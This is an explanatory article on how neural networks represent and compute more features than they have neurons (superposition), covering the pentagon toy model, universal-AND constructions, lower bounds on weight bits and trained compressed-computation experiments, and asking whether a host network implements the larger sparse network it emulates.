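# Whether a neural network computing in superposition implements the larger sparse network it emulates

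## What does it mean to say that one network runs a larger one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a single number and passes it on. Such a network can keep track of more properties of its input than it has neurons. Theorists have proved that it can also carry out the operations of a larger network that has a unit for every property, as long as only a few of the larger network's units are active at a time. The smaller network, called the *host network*, physically runs, while the larger one, called the *emulated network*, has no hardware of its own. Whether the host network runs the emulated one or only behaves much like it depends on what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. The answer matters to anyone who thinks that minds are a matter of computation.

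### Neurons, features and directions

The number that a neuron passes on is its *activation*. To produce it, the neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In most work on this subject, the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce some measure of error.

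A layer of $d$ neurons produces $d$ activations at once. One can treat them as a point in a $d$-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) and most other work in the field call the *activation space*.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents: that a sentence is in French, say, or that a picture contains a floppy ear. The tidiest arrangement would give every feature a neuron of its own, and some neurons in image-recognition networks do look like that. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, started from this puzzle: many neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. (The technical word for such neurons is *polysemantic*.)

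Their way round it was to think of a feature as a *direction* in activation space. The evidence for this was already familiar from word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model: subtract the vector for "man" from the one for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result lands near "queen". If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and currently has the value $f_i$, the activations are the sum

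$$a = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

A feature's *read-off* is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, used to recover the feature's value. The simplest read-off uses the feature's own direction as the weights, which gives $w_i \cdot a$.

What counts as a feature is less settled than this suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. It also makes the larger network part of what "feature" means. Anyone who lists a small network's features in this sense has already assumed a hypothetical larger one, so the list cannot by itself be evidence that the small network runs it.

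### Five features in two dimensions

Two activations span a plane, which can contain at most two mutually perpendicular directions. A third direction has to overlap with at least one of the others, so reading off one feature also picks up some of another. This unwanted contribution is *interference*. A network's features are in *superposition* when it has directions for more features than it has neurons, despite the resulting interference.

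Superposition depends on the directions that represent features, not on whether each neuron responds to only one feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two perpendicular features rotated 45 degrees relative to two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features do not interfere, and rotating them back restores one neuron per feature.

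Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. A matrix maps the five input values to two activations, $h = Wx$. Its transpose, with a bias and a ReLU, produces the reconstruction, $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$. Training penalised the squared error, weighting errors on more important features more heavily.

The outcome depended on *sparsity*, meaning that only a few features are active at any one time. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. At every level of sparsity, a version of the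 network without the ReLU kept only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions.

The regular pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Take five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, and number the features in order round the circle. The overlap between two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features two steps apart. Adding up the overlaps gives every read-off:

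| Active features (each at value 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network works well when only one feature is active. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a bias of −0.309 cancels the neighbours' readings. The bias also reduces the correct reading from 1 to 0.691, but slightly longer arrows compensate for this, and Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks did this. Two active neighbours also cause little trouble.

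The bias that helped before fails when features 1 and 3 are both fully on. Each of them reads 0.191, while feature 2, which is inactive, reads 0.618, so the bias would remove both active features and leave only the inactive one. Arrows 1 and 3 add up to exactly arrow 2 at 0.618 of its length. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, as they could in the toy model, then "1 and 3 fully on" and "2 on at 0.618" produce the same two activations, and no procedure that sees only the activations can tell them apart.

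If features can only be on or off, this ambiguity goes away, because only features 1 and 3 together can produce the arrow of length 0.618. Only one collision remains among the 32 possible on-off patterns. All five arrows sum to zero, so having every feature active looks identical to having none active. Shi and colleagues show the same collision for three features 120 degrees apart.

In exchange for representing three extra features, the network makes errors that are bad but infrequent. At 90 per cent sparsity, with the features independent of one another, about 92 per cent of inputs have at most one feature active. Two non-neighbours, and nothing else, are active on 3.6 per cent of inputs, and all five features are active on one input in a hundred thousand. Spacing the arrows differently would not improve on this, at least as measured by the sum of their squared overlaps. By a bound that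 Shi and colleagues review, that sum is at least 7.5 for five unit arrows in a plane, and it is exactly 7.5 for the regular pentagon.

Two dimensions also make this harder than it is in a realistic layer. The number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, so a realistic layer can hold a great many features with small overlaps, whereas the pentagon's overlaps are large. Small overlaps still add up if enough features are active at once, so sparsity is still necessary.

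### The hypothesis of 2022

From these toy networks, Elhage and colleagues conjectured that the neural networks people train in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". They suggested that a trained model might be doing "the same thing as" an imagined, much larger model that represents the same features without interference. Others adopted the idea, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, repeats it in nearly the same form, describing the observed network as a compressed simulation of a larger, sparser one.

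"Toy Models of Superposition" presents this as a hypothesis and qualifies it with "in some sense". Elsewhere, the paper says it is very unclear what to generalise from the toy models to real networks. Four years later, part of that uncertainty remains. Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes, such as rotated directions or accidents of how training began, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

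The second gap is that "simulating" and "the same thing as" could mean several things, and more measurement would not settle which is meant. A weather model simulates a storm without being one, whereas a laptop simulating an old games console really does run its games. The toy-model paper did not need to specify which meaning applied, because its purpose was to help people interpret networks, and for that the idea of a larger network only has to be helpful.

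### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon stores five values in two numbers and then recovers them. A compressed file that recorded every activation of a large network would also store all of that network's states, but nobody would say that the file was running the network. For the emulated network to run on the host, each of its states has to cause the next one.

The host network must also do this in the shared neurons. If it first unpacked its features into separate neurons, operated on them there, and then packed the results up again, it would be as big at the middle step as the network it emulates, and there would be no puzzle. The puzzle arises with *computation in superposition*, in which a network carries out more operations on the features than it has neurons, without first separating the features.

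The two abilities are easy to confuse, and for a while the theory covered mainly the first. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier models either involved almost no computation or did part of it outside superposition. This is slightly unfair to the 2022 paper, which included small trained networks that computed absolute values with shared neurons, though these were single examples and not a general method. Hänni and colleagues constructed a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how a network can carry out, in superposition, the logic that connects a given set of features, and what resources it needs to do so.

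In the constructions of *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of small circuits it can run grows only with the square of its width. A layer can therefore store many more features than it can compute with. We can't infer the size of the network it runs from the number of features it could store, because the emulated network has to be small enough for the layer to compute.

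Hänni and colleagues say that a host network *emulates* a circuit if, on sparse inputs, each of the circuit's outputs can be read off from the host with only a small error. This standard measures accuracy and leaves open whether the causes and effects inside the host are arranged as they are in the circuit. Philosophers say that a physical system *implements* a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it takes for a brain or an artificial network to implement a computation. For them, a good part of that question is which mappings between physical and computational states are admissible. In superposition, the obvious mapping of one neuron to one unit is unavailable.

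### Three possible answers

Nobody disputes that the host network implements itself, meaning the network with its own few neurons and weights. This doesn't stop it from also implementing something else, just as a laptop running machine code can also run a spreadsheet. The disagreement is over what else, if anything, the host implements.

One answer is that it also fully implements the emulated network. On this view, interference is a detail of the hardware. The voltages in a memory chip are never exactly right either, but engineers still treat its binary arithmetic as exact because the circuits restore each voltage to a clean 0 or 1 before the error can spread. In the pentagon, the bias and the ReLU do a similar job whenever a single feature is fully active. Features 1 and 3 are a problem for this answer, and a defender has to treat that case as outside the operating range, like a chip that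 has overheated. But some accounts of implementation also require the right behaviour in states that the system never enters, notably Chalmers's, which uses combinatorial state automata (abstract machines whose state is a list of components). On these accounts, the excluded cases may be the ones that matter.

A more cautious answer, and the closest to the 2022 wording, is that the host implements a noisy approximation of the emulated network. This answer counts the interference as part of what the host computes. In the pentagon, turning on feature 1 always adds 0.309 to the read-off of feature 2, while an interference-free network with five separate units has no such connection. The host agrees with that network on most sparse inputs and differs from it on others. The host's weights completely determine these differences, so "noisy" is a little misleading if it suggests randomness. Anyone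 who gives this answer still has to explain how close the approximation must be, and whether approximately implementing a computation counts as implementing it.

The deflationary answer is that the host implements only its own smaller organisation, and that the larger network is a description an observer imposes on it. The pentagon network has only two numbers in its middle layer, so its five features cannot vary independently. Fixing the read-offs of features 1 and 2 fixes all the others. Still, the observer cannot choose just any description. Where a later layer of the host has weights that pick out a feature's direction and act on it, the feature affects what the network does, whether or not anyone observes it. A defender of the deflationary answer has to explain why such effects do not add up to the larger organisation.

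The outputs are the same on all three answers, so for many purposes it would not matter which is right. It matters a good deal to anyone who holds that the right computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers (2012) defends that thesis in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, and Harnad (2012) rejects it in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*. Suppose that Chalmers is right, that some sparse network of a million units has the organisation a mind requires, and that a host of ten thousand neurons emulates it. If the host implements the emulated network, it has whatever mind goes with the million units. If it implements only its own organisation, whether it has a mind depends on whether ten thousand neurons connected in this way are enough, which is a separate question. If it implements an approximation, a defender of the thesis needs to state how much error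 is compatible with having a mind. The principle that organisation is what counts does not settle the matter, because a host network in superposition has at least two candidate organisations, with different numbers of parts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, separates at least five varieties of functionalism by the level of organisation that each treats as critical. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) likewise makes the question one of which causal organisation a system realises, and at which grain.

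## How can fewer neurons carry out more operations?

A single ReLU neuron can compute a logical AND. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. This method takes one neuron per AND. To find out how far sharing neurons could reduce that number, Hänni and colleagues chose a demanding case, the *universal AND* circuit, which takes $m$ on-off inputs and outputs the AND of every pair. With 1,000 inputs, it has 499,500 gates. The host network has to emulate this circuit with far fewer neurons.

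### When a result counts as computed

In such a host, no neuron carries the AND of any particular pair, so the definition of success has to refer to read-offs. Write $a(x)$ for the host's activations on the input pattern $x$, and let $f_1, f_2, \dots$ be features that are either 0 or 1. The features are *$\varepsilon$-linearly represented* in the activations if each feature $k$ has a read-off vector $r_k$ such that

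$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon$$

for every feature and every permitted input pattern. (The read-off may also add a constant.) For the universal AND, the features are the 499,500 ANDs, and the permitted patterns are those with at most $s$ inputs on.

This requirement is stricter than the one Elhage and colleagues set for their toy models, because the error must be small on every pattern, not just on average, and no ReLU clips off negative interference after the readout. The pentagon fails even with one feature active, since two of the inactive features then have readouts of −0.809. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, thresholding the readouts at 1/2 recovers every feature exactly.

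A looser standard would require only that some flat boundary in activation space separate the cases where a feature is on from those where it is off. Hänni and colleagues rejected it because such features may be useless to the next layer. Their example is a square centred on the origin, with one feature that is on when the horizontal coordinate is positive and another that is on when the vertical coordinate is positive. A straight line separates the on and off cases of each feature, but points on opposite sides of the line can be arbitrarily close, and a layer of neurons can move nearby points only a limited distance apart. No layer, however wide, makes the AND of these two features separable. With $\varepsilon$-linear representation, a neuron that adds the two read-offs and subtracts 1 outputs their AND with an error below $2\varepsilon$. The stricter standard is appropriate here because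 the gates of an emulated network have to feed one another.

### Sharing neurons between ANDs

In this construction, each neuron connects to each input with probability $p$, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. It therefore outputs 0 if fewer than two of its inputs are on, 1 if two are on, and 2 if three are. A positive output means that at least two of the neuron's inputs are on, but doesn't identify which. To read off the AND of a given pair of inputs, one averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

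Take 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and $p = 0.05$. Each neuron connects to about 50 inputs, so it responds to any of some 1,225 pairs. Each pair has about $10{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 25$ neurons in common. A single one of those neurons says very little about the pair, but the pair is normally the only one that all 25 share. Here is what the read-off for one pair gives on average:

| Inputs that are on | Correct AND | Average read-off |
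|---|---|---|
| both members of the pair | 1 | 1 |
| both members and one other input | 1 | 1.05 |
| one member | 0 | 0 |
| one member and one other input | 0 | 0.05 |
| one member and two others | 0 | 0.10 |
| two others | 0 | 0.0025 |

The 0.05 comes from neurons that also happen to connect to the third input. On average, 5 per cent of the pair's neurons do, or one or two out of 25, and each outputs 1 more than it should. The errors are always upward because other active inputs can only add to a neuron's total.

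They also build up. With eleven inputs on, one of them a member of the pair, the read-off for a false AND averages 0.5, and a cut at 1/2 no longer works. Some such dependence on sparsity is probably unavoidable. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* credits the complexity theorist Ryan Williams with the observation that a single layer that computed pairwise ANDs with even slightly fewer neurons than outputs, on patterns of any density, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. (The conjecture is that no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a long list of 0-1 vectors much faster than by comparing every pair.)

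Could a cleverer choice of weights avoid the interference? Not by much, at least on average. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, derive a floor that applies to any set of linear read-offs. If $F$ features share $d$ neurons, and each read-off gives 1 for its own feature, the root-mean-square interference between features is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}},$$

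which is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$ when features greatly outnumber neurons. (For five features in two dimensions, this is the bound of 7.5 that the pentagon met.) With 499,500 ANDs in 10,000 neurons the floor is 0.0099. In the random wiring, over all patterns with exactly two inputs on, the figure works out at about 0.011. This is less of an achievement than it sounds, since Borobia and colleagues found that random directions come close to the floor at every size they measured.

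### Unlucky pairs

Individual pairs can differ widely from the averages in the table. Two inputs have 25 neurons in common on average, but among the 499,500 pairs, the one with the fewest probably has only five or six. If it has six, a third input that connects to three of them raises that pair's read-off by 0.5.

A pair can also fail with slightly more neurons than that. Among the roughly 500 million ways to combine a pair with a third input, we should expect about 60 in which the third input connects to at least half of the pair's neurons. In those cases, switching on the third input and one member of the pair makes the pair's AND read 0.5 or more when it should be 0. So the example network almost certainly fails the definition at $\varepsilon = 1/2$, even on patterns with two inputs on, although nearly all its outputs are correct.

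Using ten times as many neurons, with the same $p$, would fix this. Each pair would share about 250 neurons. The average error from a third input would still be 0.05, but the worst error among the 500 million combinations would fall to roughly 0.15. The network would then have 100,000 neurons, which is still only a fifth of the number of ANDs.

The connection probability $p$ sets the average error, and the number of neurons per pair, $dp^2$, determines how far the worst-case error can be from that average. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of active inputs, $p$ can stay constant. More inputs mean more chances that some pair has an unusually large error, so $dp^2$ has to grow, but only in proportion to $\log m$. Since $p$ is constant, the total number of neurons $d$ also grows as $\log m$, while the number of ANDs grows as $m^2$. For large enough $m$, sharing neurons therefore takes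 far fewer of them than giving each AND its own.

Hänni and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by including logarithmic factors that rule out unlucky pairs. They set $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, which gives each pair about $\log^4 m$ neurons. With that many neurons, the chance of a bad draw shrinks faster than any power of $1/m$, so a wiring that works for every pair and every sparse pattern must exist. The resulting width is about $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons.

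However, Shi and colleagues put the eighth power of the logarithm at about 25 billion for a million inputs, using logarithms to base 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as the naive method of one neuron per AND. This is only an indication, because the theorem leaves a constant factor open. The proof establishes how the requirement grows but is of little use for estimating the size of a real layer. The worked example is a better guide to practical sizes, and in it sharing neurons cuts the number needed by a factor of five, or fifty if rare failures are acceptable.

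### When the inputs already overlap

So far, each of the 1,000 inputs has had a separate input line. Inside a network, the previous layer would supply them as overlapping directions in a $d$-dimensional space. To handle this, we replace each connection to an input with that input's read-off, so a neuron's weights become the sum of the read-off vectors for its random subset of inputs.

The designer multiplies a $d \times m$ matrix of connections by an $m \times d$ matrix of read-offs and installs only the product, which is $d \times d$. The list of $m$ separate feature values is used only to work out the weights. The host never unpacks its features into that list, so the computation stays in superposition.

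Carrying out more operations with fewer neurons increases interference. Each read-off has an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a neuron adds up about $pm$ read-offs. If the errors have random signs, they total about $\sqrt{pm/d}$. With $p$ near $1/\sqrt{d}$, as in the construction above, the total is about $\sqrt{m/d^{1.5}}$, which stays small only as long as $m$ is below $d^{1.5}$. The host therefore needs a width of at least about $m^{2/3}$.

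That matches the paper's abstract, which gives $m^{2/3}$ neurons (ignoring logarithms) for the universal AND with overlapping inputs, but not the theorem in the body, which gives $\sqrt{m}$. For a million inputs, these are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons.

The appendix explains most of this. Its main theorem covers a layer that computes about $m$ chosen ANDs, instead of all pairs, with an output error of about $s/\sqrt{d}$. If the incoming error is near $1/\sqrt{d}$, the theorem's condition reduces to $m < d^{1.5}$, as in the rough count. The two-thirds power is therefore the width for a layer that can be used in a chain, with error-correcting layers in between to stop the interference from building up.

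The square root is enough if the ANDs only need to be read once. The appendix derives this from the same theorem by switching off all but $\sqrt{m}$ of the inputs and taking the AND of every pair of the remaining ones. This does not seem to work, because there are then about $m$ ANDs, and the theorem still requires $m^{2/3}$ neurons, which is more than one for each remaining input. A different corollary supports the claim better. It uses random weights and reads each AND from all $d$ neurons instead of a few dozen, so individual neurons can be very noisy without doing harm. It also holds when $m$ is any fixed power of $d$, so a cube root would be enough too, and $\sqrt{m}$ isn't a minimum.

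The relevant figure for whether the host runs the larger network is $m^{2/3}$, because each layer's output has to work as the next layer's input.

### A small circuit in a single layer

The same method works for ANDs of more than two inputs. For an AND of $n$ inputs, the bias becomes $-(n-1)$, so a neuron outputs zero unless at least $n$ of its inputs are on. Each group of $n$ inputs must still share some neurons, so the wiring has to be denser. Ignoring logarithmic factors, $p$ rises from $d^{-1/2}$ to $d^{-1/n}$. With 10,000 neurons, that is 0.01 for pairs, 0.046 for triples and 0.32 for groups of eight. At 0.32, one further active input connects to about a third of the neurons that a group shares, so larger ANDs need a much wider layer for the same accuracy.

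Any logical function is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, "$x$ and ($y$ or $z$)" equals $xy + xz - xyz$, so one can read it off by adding two pairwise ANDs and subtracting a three-way AND. In a circuit with $L$ layers of two-input gates, each output depends on at most $2^L$ inputs. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a single layer of neurons can represent the circuit's outputs if it contains a block of neurons for each size of AND from 2 up to $2^L$. The width is again about $\sqrt{m}$ for a fixed depth, but it grows exponentially with depth, so the construction is practical only for shallow circuits.

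(The theorem also gives the error as about $m^{-1/3}$, which cannot be right for every circuit of $m$ outputs at this width. With $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, the floor of Borobia and colleagues is about $m^{-1/4}$, which is larger. An error of $m^{-1/3}$ would fit a width of $m^{2/3}$.)

This result is a reason to be careful with the word "emulate". In the original circuit, the gate for "$y$ or $z$" computes its output first and passes it to the AND gate. In the one-layer host, the neurons for $xy$, $xz$ and $xyz$ all respond at once, and the answer is a sum over them. It may also be possible to read "$y$ or $z$" off the same layer, but it would appear alongside the final answer and play no part in causing it. The host therefore gets every output right without carrying out the circuit's intermediate steps. Constructions that chain layer after layer do keep the order of the steps, so they give much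 better grounds for saying that the larger network is running.

### What the read-offs leave out

The neuron count in the all-pairs result leaves out the read-offs. In the example, the neurons have about 500,000 incoming connections in total, while the read-offs for all the pairs have about 12.5 million non-zero weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies trained networks on the same task, defends leaving out the read-offs on the ground that the neurons are the bottleneck and the read-off layer stands in for later layers that would use a large share of the ANDs. That is reasonable for studying what one layer can do, but a later layer uses only the ANDs that its own weights pick out, and those weights are part of the host.

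Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, examined the opposite extreme, where every AND has its own threshold unit and only the width of the stored vector is limited. They assumed random feature directions and $k$ active features out of $m$, and calculated the width at which the units go from failing to succeeding. When $k$ is very small compared with $m$, this width is between 2 and 16 times $k\log m$. The factor is 2 if the thresholds can be adjusted and all outputs need only be correct with high probability. It is 16 if the thresholds stay halfway between the two answers and the expected number of errors must go to zero, which is a stricter condition on errors because one unlucky pattern can cause many at once.

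For a million features with 20 active, their formulas (which are exact only in the limit) give widths of roughly 3,200 to 5,400. A vector of a few thousand numbers can therefore determine the values of half a trillion pairwise ANDs. But Li and colleagues need half a trillion units to compute them, so storage evidently doesn't limit a host with few neurons.

### How many bits the weights must hold

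The number of weights in the host limits what it can compute. The universal AND is unusual because one sentence describes it completely. Most circuits compute only particular ANDs, and the weights have to encode which ones.

In the latest revision of *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit fix the architecture and let the weights select the task. A task is an ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, chosen from all the pairs of $m$ inputs, and the host network's outputs must follow the same order. In their proof, a sender and a receiver both know the architecture, including how to read its outputs. The sender picks a list and transmits only the weights that make the network compute it. The receiver runs the network on every pattern with two inputs on and recovers the list by noting which output responds each time. The weights therefore encode the whole list, so for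 almost all lists they must take up at least as many bits as are needed to distinguish all the possible lists.

A million inputs form about 500 billion pairs, so specifying an ordered list of a million pairs to AND takes about 38.9 million bits. At eight bits per weight, the host needs at least 4.9 million weights. If those weights are all in one square matrix, the host needs at least 2,200 neurons.

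The weights need on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. This holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, because the argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. The limit on neurons also assumes square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. The host then needs on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons, so $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ outputs.

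The bound still holds for networks that make mistakes, as real networks do. Adler and Shavit consider a network that is permanently wrong on a fixed fraction of patterns, below one half. The receiver then recovers a slightly corrupted list, so the sender uses only lists that differ in enough places for the receiver to find the nearest one, as in an error-correcting code. For this part of the argument, they count only reorderings of a single list and test the network only on patterns that turn on one of the listed ANDs. On other patterns every output should be 0, so a network that always output 0 would score very well if those patterns were included. With a million ANDs and a tenth of the answers wrong, the weights still need at least 14.5 million bits.

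These proofs rely heavily on the ordering of the outputs. If only the set of ANDs matters, and the set contains at most half of all pairs, the bound for networks with errors drops to the order of $m'$ bits and requires an error rate below one in eight.

The all-pairs construction does not break the bound, even though describing its 500,000 random connections takes under 3 million bits and an ordered list of 499,500 ANDs takes 8.7 million. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound concerns an architecture that must be able to compute any list, while the all-pairs task is one fixed computation. There is only one way to choose all the pairs, so the choice takes no bits. The order of the outputs is in the read-offs, which the count of connections left out.

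Adler and Shavit come close to the lower limit by constructing a host with on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. It computes any list of $m'$ ANDs without errors, in a fixed number of layers, when at most two inputs are on. Here $m'$ is the number of outputs, whereas the $m$ in Hänni and colleagues' $\sqrt{m}$ is the number of inputs. For the ANDs of all pairs of 1,000 inputs, $\sqrt{m'}$ is about 707 and $\sqrt{m}$ is about 32. With $v$ inputs on, the width increases by a factor of about $v2^v\log m$.

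In the universal AND of Hänni and colleagues, each input has a random set of neurons, and the neurons where two sets overlap compute the AND of that pair. Adler and Shavit instead give each *output* a random set of neurons and route both of its inputs there. This is efficient when an input takes part in few ANDs. Inputs that take part in more than $m'^{1/4}$ of them would have to be routed to too many of the layer's neurons, so the construction handles those separately, assigning sets of neurons to the inputs instead of the outputs.

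When a fixed number of features are active at once, a layer can store $m'$ features in on the order of $\log m'$ neurons, exponentially fewer than it needs to compute an arbitrary list of $m'$ features. According to Adler and Shavit, nothing before these results ruled out a layer computing as many features as it could store.

The emulated circuit of a million ANDs has far more units than its host, but each unit has only two incoming wires. Writing out its wiring diagram takes two 20-bit numbers per gate, or 40 million bits. The lower limit for the host's weights was 38.9 million bits, so describing the host takes not many fewer bits than describing the circuit. Superposition reduces the number of neurons by packing the same wiring information into dense connections between them.

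A layer of ten thousand neurons with one square matrix of eight-bit weights holds 800 million bits. If the weights must be able to encode any such wiring with as many inputs as gates, those bits are enough for at most about 17 million gates. The last section's hypothetical sparse network of a million units, running on ten thousand neurons, is well within that limit.

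## Do trained networks compute this way?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may never produce them. It could instead produce a network that computes the most useful functions properly and leaves out the rest. So far, researchers have observed trained networks computing in superposition only in very small models built for the purpose.

### Absolute values on shared neurons

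The earliest trained example is from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to output the absolute value of each input. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly for one input, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A network with three inputs and six neurons learned this solution.

In the next experiment, the network had 100 inputs and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. Each input was 20 per cent less important than the one before it, so the first 20 made up nearly 99 per cent of the total importance, leaving little to gain from the other 80. Even so, when the inputs were sparse enough, the network shared its neurons among features and represented more than 40 of them, whereas with dense inputs each neuron handled only one feature.

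Some neurons were shared unevenly between features. For example, a neuron might receive feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and pass its output on to A with weight ½ and to B with weight 2. When B is −1, the neuron outputs ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. When A is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a large error of 4 to B's. The trained network had another neuron that pushed B's output far below zero in exactly those cases, so the ReLU on the output set it to zero. A network with separate neurons for each absolute value would not need this connection.

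The evidence for all this comes from the weights. Elhage and colleagues could not compare errors at different levels of sparsity to measure how much the sharing helped, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

### A hundred ReLUs on fifty neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that receives 100 sparse inputs, each between −1 and 1 when active, and has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for every one. A *residual connection*, which bypasses the neurons, supplies the $x_i$ term, so the network's 50 neurons have to compute 100 ReLUs.

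The naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 ReLUs and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so its 50 neurons seemed to be computing more than 50 ReLUs. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should.

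They were right to be careful. In work first presented at a workshop in 2025, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The original network first gives each input a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and at the end it reads the outputs off along the same directions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, so the bypass delivers each $x_i$ with about 3 per cent of every other active input mixed in, with a random sign. To reach the target, the neurons therefore have to produce

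$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where $M$ is a 100 × 100 matrix that cancels the unwanted mixing. In effect, the training labels for the neurons contain noise.

Bhagat and colleagues trained 50 neurons directly on these labels and reproduced the original result. When they set $M$ to zero, which makes the labels clean, the trained network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. The naive solution ignores half of the ReLUs, and ignoring one adds 1/6 to the loss on average, so its loss is 0.0833 per feature. When they took a network already trained with mixing and continued its training on clean labels, it went straight back to the naive loss. This rules out the idea that the noise merely helped training find good weights.

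They also varied the amount of mixing by changing the size of the entries in a random $M$. The loss was lowest when the entries were about 0.03, which is close to the mixing that 1,000 dimensions produce. Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline at that size.

With clean labels, the network can't do better than the naive solution, at least when inputs come one at a time. If each input is turned fully on by itself, the outputs form a 100 × 100 table that should have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But the outputs are computed from only 50 neurons, so the table's rank is at most 50, and the closest table of that rank has a total squared error of 50. The naive solution already achieves this, with an error of 1 on each of the 50 inputs it ignores.

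Sharing neurons can match the naive solution but can't beat it. For example, if each neuron serves two inputs and sends half of its output to each of the two corresponding outputs, turning on one input puts both outputs at 0.5, when one should be 1 and the other 0. The two squared errors add up to 0.5, which is also the naive solution's average.

Mixing changes the target table from the identity matrix to $I + M$, which is larger in some directions and smaller in others. A network that devotes its 50 neurons to the larger directions leaves less than 50 undone, without computing any more ReLUs. The trained neurons did roughly this, reading from and writing to directions that lay mostly among the 50 that $I + M$ stretches most. Heavier mixing probably stops helping because most incoming weights were non-negative, so a negative input on its own leaves the neurons at zero and its mixing uncorrected.

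Shi and colleagues point out that Bhagat and colleagues report single training runs without error bars. A hand-built network derived only from $M$ also beat the naive loss, but its loss was higher than the trained network's, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Neither gap affects the rank argument, which alone shows that low squared error was the wrong sign of superposition to look for in this task.

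(The argument doesn't carry over to the absolute-value networks of 2022. Those had a ReLU on each output, which removes negative interference after the read-off and lifts the limit on rank.)

### Changing the penalty

The tie between sharing and not sharing depends on squaring the errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the 100 inputs and 50 neurons, removed the residual connection so that the labels were clean, and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of the square. In the example with two inputs per neuron, the fourth powers of the two errors add up to 0.125, while the naive average is still 0.5, so many small errors now add much less to the loss than one large one.

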